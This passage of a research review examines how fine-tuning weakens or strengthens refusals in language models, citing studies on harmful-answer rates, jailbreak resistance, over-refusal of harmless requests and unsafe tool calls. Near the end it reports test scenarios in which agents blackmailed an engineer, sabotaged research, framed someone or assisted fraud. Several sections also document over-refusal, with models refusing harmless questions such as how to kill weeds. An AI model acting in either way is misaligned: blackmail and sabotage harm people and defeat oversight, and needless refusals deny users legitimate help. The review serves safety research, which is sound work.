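Having a model reread its own first answer isn't enough. The initial nutrition models' error stayed high when they did this, at 36.6, and the fine-tuned models recognized only 17.9% of unrelated inputs. Averaging the initial and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities also failed, recognizing between 11% and 44% of a sample of 100 unrelated inputs, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the word "contributes", which the fine-tuned models gave such a high probability that it was usually still chosen after averaging.

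The main drawback is that every request takes two passes. For mathematics and coding, the second pass added at most 13% to the number of generated tokens, because the fine-tuned models' reasoning was already long. For nutrition, it added between 30% and 198%. Both models also have to be available, although with LoRA they could share the original weights.

The result depends on how well the initial model follows instructions. On MathIF, initial models with 7 billion weights sometimes returned only the final number and dropped the required wording. With the method, these models scored an average of 7.5 points below their original score for following the rules, compared with 1.8 points for models with 32 billion weights. The initial model also usually keeps harmful first answers, so it is a poor check on them.

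## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken refusals in the same way?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow instructions such as writing a letter or keeping to a word limit. The two use much the same methods, so harmless fine-tuning might weaken both refusals and instruction following. To test whether it weakens refusals, researchers send a fine-tuned model a set of harmful requests and have another model judge the replies. Most studies call the share of harmful replies the "attack success rate" even when there was no attack, so "harmful-answer rate" is a clearer name.

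### From Llama-2 to newer models

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 by fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless instructions with helpful answers. *Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Llama-2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 0% of the time. On the same test, the rate was 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca and 12.1% after one pass through Dolly.

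Fine-tuning can weaken refusals far more in newer models, even with far less data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The last column shows results on BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | MMLU | BoolQ |
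|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
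| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% | 86.6% |

With 100 examples from Dolly instead, full training raised the rates to 66.9% in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen.

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are much more fragile than other abilities, but they compare refusals with tests of knowledge and reading. Shi and colleagues' models lost 45 points on IFEval while their MMLU scores barely changed. If refusal, like instruction following, depends on how the model writes its answer, we would expect a large fall in refusals and a smaller fall in MMLU scores. Running IFEval on Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models would show whether refusals are more fragile than instruction following.

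The training settings were also aggressive. Full training on 100 examples took only 25 updates, but the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate at which Qwen2.5-7B lost 33 points on IFEval after tool-use training. The 14-point drop on MMLU after training on 100 ordinary examples suggests that less aggressive settings would have caused smaller declines on every measure.

### Broad data can do more harm than a single task

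Alpaca and Dolly cover many tasks, so they aren't narrow as biomedical questions are, but in all their answers the assistant helps. A model that helped with every request would have the same training loss as one that still refused the harmful ones. On the first view, compliance is therefore part of the form that the model learns and applies everywhere.

Training on one well-defined task can do less harm. Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat separately on seven tasks, including true-or-false questions, multiple-choice exams and school mathematics, with one pass through the data for each. None of the resulting models gave a harmful answer on the test where the model trained on Alpaca had given them 16.1% of the time. On a second test, all of them gave harmful answers less often than the original model, which did so 19% of the time. GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 0.19%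 after training on one of these tasks.

A low harmful-answer rate doesn't prove that a model still refuses. If it answers a harmful request with "B" or "True", the judge finds nothing harmful, so the same misplaced habit that sharply lowers an IFEval score looks like safety. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because a training set of worked mathematics solutions, which run to several sentences, also gave a rate of 0%. The choice of model may matter too, since Llama-2 7B Chat refused 78% of 50 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I shoot a photo?"

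### Refusal as a matter of the first few words

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues with the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A reply that begins "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins "Here are" usually goes on to help. If safety training mainly changes how replies begin, fine-tuning can undo it by changing only those first few tokens.

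As with one-sentence answers, the same shift in log-odds can have very different effects. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 5. A model that refused a harmful request 99% of the time will then refuse it 40% of the time, while one that started at 99.99% will still refuse it 98.5% of the time. A test with a few hundred requests would hardly distinguish the two models before fine-tuning.

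The training loss also suggests how harmless examples could cause such a shift. Training on harmless requests mainly makes helpful openings more likely. It hardly lowers the probability of "I'm sorry", which is already close to zero on these requests. Because the model uses the same weights for harmful requests, part of the increase in helpful openings carries over to them. Wang and colleagues found that the first token of an answer tended to have a high loss in a sample of Dolly examples, so training has a strong effect at the point where a reply turns toward helping or refusing.

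They also followed models through training and often found a delayed collapse in safety. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved quickly toward those of a model trained on harmful answers, but its score from a safety judge fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, while the score dropped below 1. A steady shift in log-odds would produce a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's score declined more evenly during training on Alpaca.

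Guo and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters by supplying it themselves. They gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000, then fine-tuned each on 100 Alpaca examples. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the harmful-answer rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model given 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model given 10,000. They argue that the models must have kept their knowledge of what is harmful, because the phrase itself contains none.

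This experiment needs a control with harmless requests, because any model that has just written "I'm sorry" is likely to decline, whatever the user asked for. If the same opening made the models refuse to give a cake recipe, the result would show only that they can finish a refusal once it has started. The first model's remaining rate of 34.9% also shows that the opening doesn't always lead to a refusal.

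### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns what is harmful during pretraining, and that safety training only connects this knowledge to refusals near the model's output. Harmless fine-tuning would then disrupt the connection but leave the knowledge intact, so the refusal would be unused rather than erased, in the terms used earlier.

Their most informative evidence comes from reading the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last, which gives every possible first token a score. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin refusals with the highest among tokens that begin helpful answers. In the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score was higher by the final layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the helpful score rose sooner and went higher. We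 would expect this from the training loss, which mainly raises the scores of helpful openings.

A second experiment copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal tokens' original lead. The model computes its token scores directly from that state, so copying it was almost certain to restore the original scores wherever the damage had occurred. The result therefore doesn't prove that the final layer causes the change in behavior, as Guo and colleagues claim. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers can still override a state from the safe model.

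The third piece of evidence is a measure of curvature, based on how strongly the probability of a refusal depends on the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this measure rose to 11.2 times its earlier value in one part of the final layer, compared with only 1.2 times for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the mechanism that produces refusals fragile.

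The rise could instead result from the lost refusals. Their measure averages squared gradients on refusal answers, which are large when the model gives those answers a low probability. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to score high, whatever made it stop. To show that curvature rises first, they would need to find the increase while the model still refuses.

Quick recovery also fits the routing account. After training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful-answer rate, ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. This result, like the repair of Zheng and colleagues' Llama-2 model with ten refusals, is convincing only if the model still answers harmless requests.

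### Audio models that recognize harm but don't refuse

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied models that answer spoken questions, in which an encoder turns sound into input for a language model. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the language model on harmless spoken questions, so any loss of refusals had to come from changes to the language model.

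Fine-tuning on randomly chosen questions raised the harmful-answer rate of Audio Flamingo 3 from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, depending on the amount of data. To find a direction associated with refusing, Roh and colleagues took the original model's average activations for harmful requests it had refused and subtracted the average for those it had answered. After fine-tuning on audio, the activations in the later layers had a much smaller component along this direction.

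They conclude that the models still recognize harmful requests and have only stopped refusing them. The fixed encoder alone doesn't establish this. It guarantees that the language model receives the same input as before, but the language model must also recognize that input as harmful, and training changed the language model. The direction is uncertain too, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had originally answered just one of the 520 harmful requests, so one half of its comparison is a single example.

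Roh and colleagues found better evidence when they told the damaged models to refuse harmful requests. The models' rates of harmful answers on the same test fell to nearly zero. Unless the models were refusing everything, they must still have been able to tell which requests were harmful.

Roh and colleagues also state that fine-tuning overwrites both recognition and refusal in text models, unlike in audio models. But Guo and colleagues found that signs of refusal survived inside a text model that had mostly stopped refusing. Whether the input is speech or text seems to matter, but the effect differs between models. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts of a set of questions lowered its harmful-answer rate to 2.1%, while training it on the spoken versions raised the rate to 20.2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than on speech (9.4%).

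### Which harmless examples cost the most

Two harmless training sets of the same size can affect refusals very differently. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by predicted risk and used LoRA to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 examples from a different part of the ranking. The harmful-answer rate was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest. The same ranking worked for larger models, although the riskiest group had a smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, where the rates were 28.9% and 2.0%.

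Similarity to harmful requests is one predictor of the loss. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples and found that its harmful-answer rate was 76.2% with randomly chosen examples, but 52.7% with those whose gradients were least like those of harmful training data. In the audio models, training on harmless questions close to harmful requests led to rates as high as 87%. Training on questions far from harmful requests lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rates, but Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse in most tests.

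We would expect this from the product of gradients, since training a model to help with some prompts most affects its responses to similar ones. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hsiung and colleagues that connects weaker refusals to similarity between the new data and the data used in safety training. Examples of both kinds may affect how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

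When Wang and colleagues sorted Dolly by answer length, they found no consistent relationship between the length of the training answers and the rate of harmful answers. Training on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, gave the lowest rate, at 1.8%. This doesn't show that the model kept its refusals, because, as with the multiple-choice tasks, a model trained on such answers may reply too briefly to do harm.

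Including reasoning in the training answers may help preserve refusals. After two audio models were trained on spoken questions with written-out reasoning, they showed smaller increases in harmful answers on one test, and on another they gave harmful answers less often than before training. Roh and colleagues report that the models sometimes began to comply and then corrected themselves while reasoning. In these cases, reasoning gives the model another chance to refuse before it answers, so the first few words don't decide the outcome.

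### Refusals and other abilities in the same models

The fairest comparison measures refusals and instruction following in the same fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their average drop. WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak measures resistance to requests disguised to get past safety training. We can't tell from an average whether the safety scores changed in the same way as the other scores.

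*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* gives separate scores for the same two tests. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after two Qwen2.5 models underwent supervised fine-tuning, with settings chosen for both learning and retention.

| Model and task | IFEval | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | −9.0 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| 7B, tool use | −7.4 | −3.5 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
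| 7B, bar exam | −22.9 | −12.0 | −10.9 | −0.2 |
| 14B, chemistry | −4.4 | −2.0 | −7.9 | −1.1 |
| 14B, tool use | −3.7 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| 14B, bar exam | −2.2 | −6.4 | −17.7 | −0.2 |

Refusal of plain harmful requests fell less than IFEval scores in five of the six rows, so on this evidence refusal isn't especially fragile. MMLU scores hardly changed, so comparing refusals with MMLU alone would have made them look fragile here too.

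Resistance to disguised requests, measured by WildJailbreak, fell proportionally more than IFEval scores in every row. The 7-billion-weight model started at only 21.5% on WildJailbreak and the larger one at 32.8%, so small drops are proportionally large. Bar-exam training removed about half of this resistance in both models.

Across the settings that Joshi and colleagues tried for chemistry, most abilities rose and fell together. Harsher training damages nearly every ability at once, so their scores would be correlated even if the abilities were lost for different reasons. Two abilities can also decline by very different amounts, as in the bar-exam results, where the larger model lost 2 points on IFEval and nearly 18 on WildJailbreak.

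Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own text, didn't solve this. The larger model still lost 16.1 points on WildJailbreak after self-distillation on the bar exam data. On chemistry and tool use, both models lost more jailbreak resistance with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Are careful settings enough?

The evidence for careful settings is strongest where the new task is easy to learn. After gentle training on chemistry or tool use, the Qwen models lost at most 3.5 points on WildGuardTest and still made most of the available gains. Training on Wang and colleagues' riskiest Dolly examples led to a harmful-answer rate of 13.9% at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 71.3% at their usual 5 × 10⁻⁵. Both of Guo and colleagues' models had slightly lower harmful-answer rates after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples than before it.

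The LoRA models may be safer partly because they learned less. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how well the models had learned to answer Alpaca's instructions, so their LoRA and full-training runs may not be comparable. With 5,000 examples, LoRA no longer protected Llama-3.1-8B, whose harmful-answer rate rose to 44.8%. Its MMLU score fell only 3 points and its BoolQ score rose, so a developer watching those tests would have had no reason to worry.

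Even when a developer tests safety, averaging the scores can hide a problem, as it did for IFEval. Under Joshi and colleagues' selection rule, the larger model's 17.7-point fall on WildJailbreak lowered the total score by only 2 points, while its gain on the bar exam raised it by 19.9. Settings that are a good compromise under this rule can still be unacceptable to someone who has to release the model.

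Refusals therefore seem to need their own protection, even if they are no more fragile than other behavior. One option is to mix safety examples into the training set, but their format and style matter. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite safety examples to match the format and style of the new task, then mixed them into training data they had altered to weaken refusals. In most cases, the harmful-answer rate stayed below 5% when rewritten examples made up 1% of the mixture. With safety examples in their usual format, the rate was sometimes above 40%, even when they made up half of the mixture.

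This is further evidence that models tie behavior to the form of the prompt. Training refusals in one format doesn't fully protect them in another, just as rehearsing free text didn't fully protect replies in a chat. The rewritten examples also made the model refuse more harmless questions than ordinary safety examples did, though still fewer than the original Llama-2 refused. They reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly.

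### Testing the model that people will use

A safety test of the initial model doesn't cover its fine-tuned versions, and it may not show which of several models will be safest after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training lowered the harmful-answer rate of both Llama and Qwen to 0% before fine-tuning. The table shows their rates after full training on the same number of Alpaca examples.

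| Extra safety examples | Llama before | Llama after 100 | Qwen before | Qwen after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

In three of the four cases, the model with extra safety training looked perfect before fine-tuning but ended up worse than the model without it. Measuring the probability of refusal, as well as counting refusals, might give an earlier warning.

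Testing one fine-tuned version doesn't cover the next one either. The rates of 71.3% and 2.6% for Qwen3-8B came from the same initial model, settings and data source, and only the choice of 1,000 examples differed. Developers therefore need to repeat safety tests after each fine-tuning run, with both plain and disguised harmful requests. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that refuses too much, and ordinary requests that need a full answer, because a model that can only write "True" would otherwise pass as safe.

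## What happens when the safety training is itself small and narrow?

A set of a thousand refusals is also a narrow fine-tuning set, because the requests are all harmful and the answers all decline in similar words. If training on short biomedical answers can make a model brief everywhere, training on refusals might make it refuse harmless requests, or answer without first working through the problem. The training might also have too little effect, so the model refuses in chat but still does harm when it can act through tools.

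### Short refusals and lost reasoning

Training a model to reason at length before it answers often weakens its refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the refusals of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They trained all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is just "I should not answer this question!" The reasoning in SafeChain is long and differs from one request to the next.

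The table includes the chat model from which developers had made s1.1-32B. AIME is a mathematics test, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
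| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) reported a far smaller loss of reasoning accuracy from a set of the same size. For each example, DeepSeek-R1 read a harmful request and a written safety policy, reasoned about which rules applied, and answered. Another model scored about 41,000 of these examples, and the researchers chose 1,000 from those with full marks. They used these to train five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. On average, the share of safe answers rose from 54% to 94%, while reasoning accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 60.1%.

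The two studies used different models, and Huang and colleagues' learning rate was five times as high, so we can't conclude from them that reasoning about policy protects a model and short refusals damage it.

### Replications with matched settings

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained one model, s1.1-7B, on both sets at the higher rate. They added a third set, R1-ACT, whose reasoning always follows three steps: understand the request, judge whether it is harmful, and decide how to respond. They also had s1.1-7B rephrase each set and trained it on the rephrased version. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

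| Safety set | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

STAR-1 still did the least damage, but the drop was now 17 points instead of 1. R1-ACT did nearly as much harm as DirectRefusal, so including some reasoning before a refusal isn't enough to prevent the damage. R1-ACT's fixed steps may have been as easy for the model to apply everywhere as DirectRefusal's fixed sentence.

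The gains from rewriting fit the third view, that damage comes from text the model would not have written. But when a model puts "I should not answer this question!" in its own words, its answers will probably be longer and more varied, so rewriting changes their form as well as their source. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, although those answers also contained reasoning. When seven models each trained on their own safety answers, their reasoning accuracy rose by about a point on average. To get these answers, Lee and colleagues told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then removed this instruction before training. The training sets also included the models' own answers to harmless requests.

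Lee and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal and STAR-1 training on the same seven models with LoRA. Reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.5 points with DirectRefusal and 0.9 with STAR-1. Training can therefore avoid a large loss in reasoning, even with short refusals, though the models also learned less about refusing. In one test, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests before DirectRefusal and still did so for 24% afterward.

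Safety examples also seem to work best in the format a model already uses. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1's examples, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points in three reasoning models. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better, with 96.7% safe answers without the reasoning and 93.1% with it.

It isn't clear how training on short refusals lowers mathematics scores. The models might skip the working or refuse the problems outright. Xie and colleagues suggest that their models repeated the refusal template on mathematics problems, but the answers they describe checking were replies to a safety test. Counting how many of the wrong mathematics answers were refusals would settle this.

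### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill weeds?" Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used an early version in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on 20,000 general instructions mixed with up to 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the model's answers much less harmful and hardly changed its scores on three multiple-choice tests. But with 2,000, or 9% of the mixture, it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless requests.

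More recent studies agree that over-refusal happens but report different rates. After training on STAR-1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 2.4% of the harmless XSTest requests in Lee and colleagues' LoRA run and 36.4% in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). In Xie and colleagues' run at a high learning rate, s1.1-7B refused 50.8%. *STAR-S* (2026) lists STAR-1 among the methods with low over-refusal and weak safety. The over-refusal rate therefore depends on the model and the training settings as well as the safety set. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on the short refusals in DirectRefusal consistently caused more over-refusal than training on STAR-1. Models refused between 8% and 84% of harmless requests after DirectRefusal and between 1% and 22% after STAR-1.

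Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each set:

| Safety set | Safe answers, ten examples | Harmless requests refused, ten examples | Harmless requests refused, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 56.2% | 18.8% |

They take the rise in safe answers, from 38.3%, as a sign that the model could already identify what was harmful and needed only a few examples to start answering safely. Zheng and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when ten refusals restored a Llama-2 model's safety. The over-refusal figures weaken that conclusion, because the original s1.1-7B had refused none of these harmless requests. This means much of what the ten examples taught it was to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

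The total number of safety examples matters less here than in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, probably because the training data here included no general examples to balance them, so even a set of only ten examples would consist entirely of refusals.

### Why contrasting pairs limit the spread

A contrasting pair is a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. In an invented model, training can raise the log-odds of a refusal by *a* on every request, by *k* on requests containing the word "kill", and by *h* on requests with a harmful aim. Training must raise the log-odds by 6 for "How do I kill my neighbor?" Before training, the log-odds of refusing the question about killing weeds are −5, a probability of 0.7%. The table shows the result of gradient descent when the harmless examples must keep their original log-odds.

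| Training examples | a | k | h | Probability of refusing the question about weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | 2 | 2 | 2 | 27% |
| The harmful request and a cake recipe | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| The harmful request and the question about weeds | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.7% |

Training on the cake recipe stops the model from refusing everything, but doesn't teach it to ignore the word "kill". This would explain why 20,000 general instructions preserved LLaMA's other abilities without preventing over-refusal. The question about weeds differs from the harmful request only in its aim, so the model has to rely on the aim to tell them apart. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this kind of over-refusal in a STAR-1 model, which refused a harmless request because it contained "weed".

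Wang and colleagues tried such pairs on two models. They had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests in STAR-1 into harmless ones with a similar structure, and added 915 of these with helpful answers. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, and average reasoning accuracy rose by about a point. Safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. We would also expect this drop from the invented model, because a model that can no longer use suspicious words as a cue will answer some harmful requests whose aim it fails to recognize.

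R1-ACT supports the same idea less directly. Training on its full set, which includes harmless requests, led to 18.8% over-refusal, while training on a ten-example version with only harmful requests led to 56.2%. But the full set is also about a hundred times larger, which may explain part of the difference, since a larger set reduced over-refusal by 19 points with STAR-1.

Including harmless examples in a safety dataset doesn't guarantee a good balance between refusing and helping, and a model can evidently still learn to help too readily. SafeChain also contains harmless examples, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on it kept over-refusal at 2% or less but raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a test of plainly harmful requests, from 4.5% to 39.0%.

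### Does refusal in chat carry over to tools?

Narrow safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests and still answer harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that training a model to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" transferred poorly to instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the STAR-1 model refused 36.4% of harmless requests, but it also gave unsafe answers 45% of the time when it had to work out the harmful aim from scattered pieces of text. When the aim was stated directly, all its answers were safe.

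The difference matters more for agents, which can send messages or move money before anyone reads their reply. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The gap doesn't come only from having tools available, because the wording also differed: the version with tools asked for specific ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with tools still recognize harmful requests, but that this recognition leads to refusal less reliably.

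In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training on a small set of chat refusals would carry over to tool use. They trained seven models on 80 refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved tools. They then asked each model to use a web page for a harmful purpose and counted how often it fetched the page.

Seven models were trained on the same 160 examples, and the refusals transferred in three of them. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The other four lost some or all of their ordinary tool use. Llama-3.2-3B made only 81% of harmless calls, two models stopped making them, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single training run.

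A written refusal is also poor evidence that a model made no harmful call. Before this training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a refusal in the same reply.

### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic found the same gap in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used chats without tools. When tested as an agent in fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve its goal. It did so 22% of the time on average.

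The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. These answers explained the ethical considerations more fully, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The difference remained when the sets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

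In a third dataset, which was less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but takes no action. Training on 3 million tokens of this data lowered the rate to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of the agent scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on scenarios like those in a test can therefore improve the test score much more than it improves the model's behavior in other situations.

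Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from demonstrations alone. The results support this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The unrevised answers probably contained some reasons too, since they were written under an instruction to answer in line with the constitution. The quality or content of the explanation may therefore matter more than whether there is one.

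Adding variety to reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests also helped. The model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests when the researchers used more varied background instructions and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. They made both changes at once, so the benefit may not come from the tool descriptions.

### What the laboratories say they are doing

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, reflects a similar preference for reasons. It explains why Claude should behave in particular ways and reserves firm rules for some of the most dangerous cases. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI dropped much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style in an October 2026 update, saying that capable models need judgment in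 situations the instructions don't cover. It also said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

These are statements of intent, and publishing reasons doesn't show that a model has learned them. Anthropic has some measurements from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, then gave it ordinary chat training. The model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications. This fits the fourth view, because the documents affect what the later examples imply about the model's character.

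Both studies come from Anthropic and its fellows program and use Anthropic's training methods, so other developers may not get the same results. Better training has not removed the problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents in tests.

### Safety data at the end or throughout

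A developer can add refusals in a final round of training or mix them into earlier rounds. Adding them last resembles the narrow fine-tuning that damages instruction following, while mixing them in lets the model keep practicing its other abilities on general examples. Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals in and found almost no loss of ability. Huang and colleagues added short refusals last, and their model lost 31 points. Wang and colleagues also added refusals last, but their model lost only about one point. Bianchi and colleagues also used LoRA on a base model that had no long reasoning to lose, so their better result may not be due to mixing alone.

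*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety interventions began within a run of 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and may have helped. But models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the result doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data.

Early safety training is useful only if it survives later fine-tuning. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training also targeted harmlessness, so it was an easier test than a long stage of coding or mathematics would have been.

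None of these studies compares mixing refusals into a model's original training data with adding the same refusals to the same model afterward. A direct test would use a reasoning model's original training data and 1,000 refusals in two runs, with the refusals mixed in during one and added last in the other, and the same number of updates on each example. Repeating both runs with 1,000 harmless requests that resemble the refused ones would show whether pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones matters more than timing. The researchers would need to score reasoning, XSTest and tool use, since a model can do well on any one of these while failing the others.
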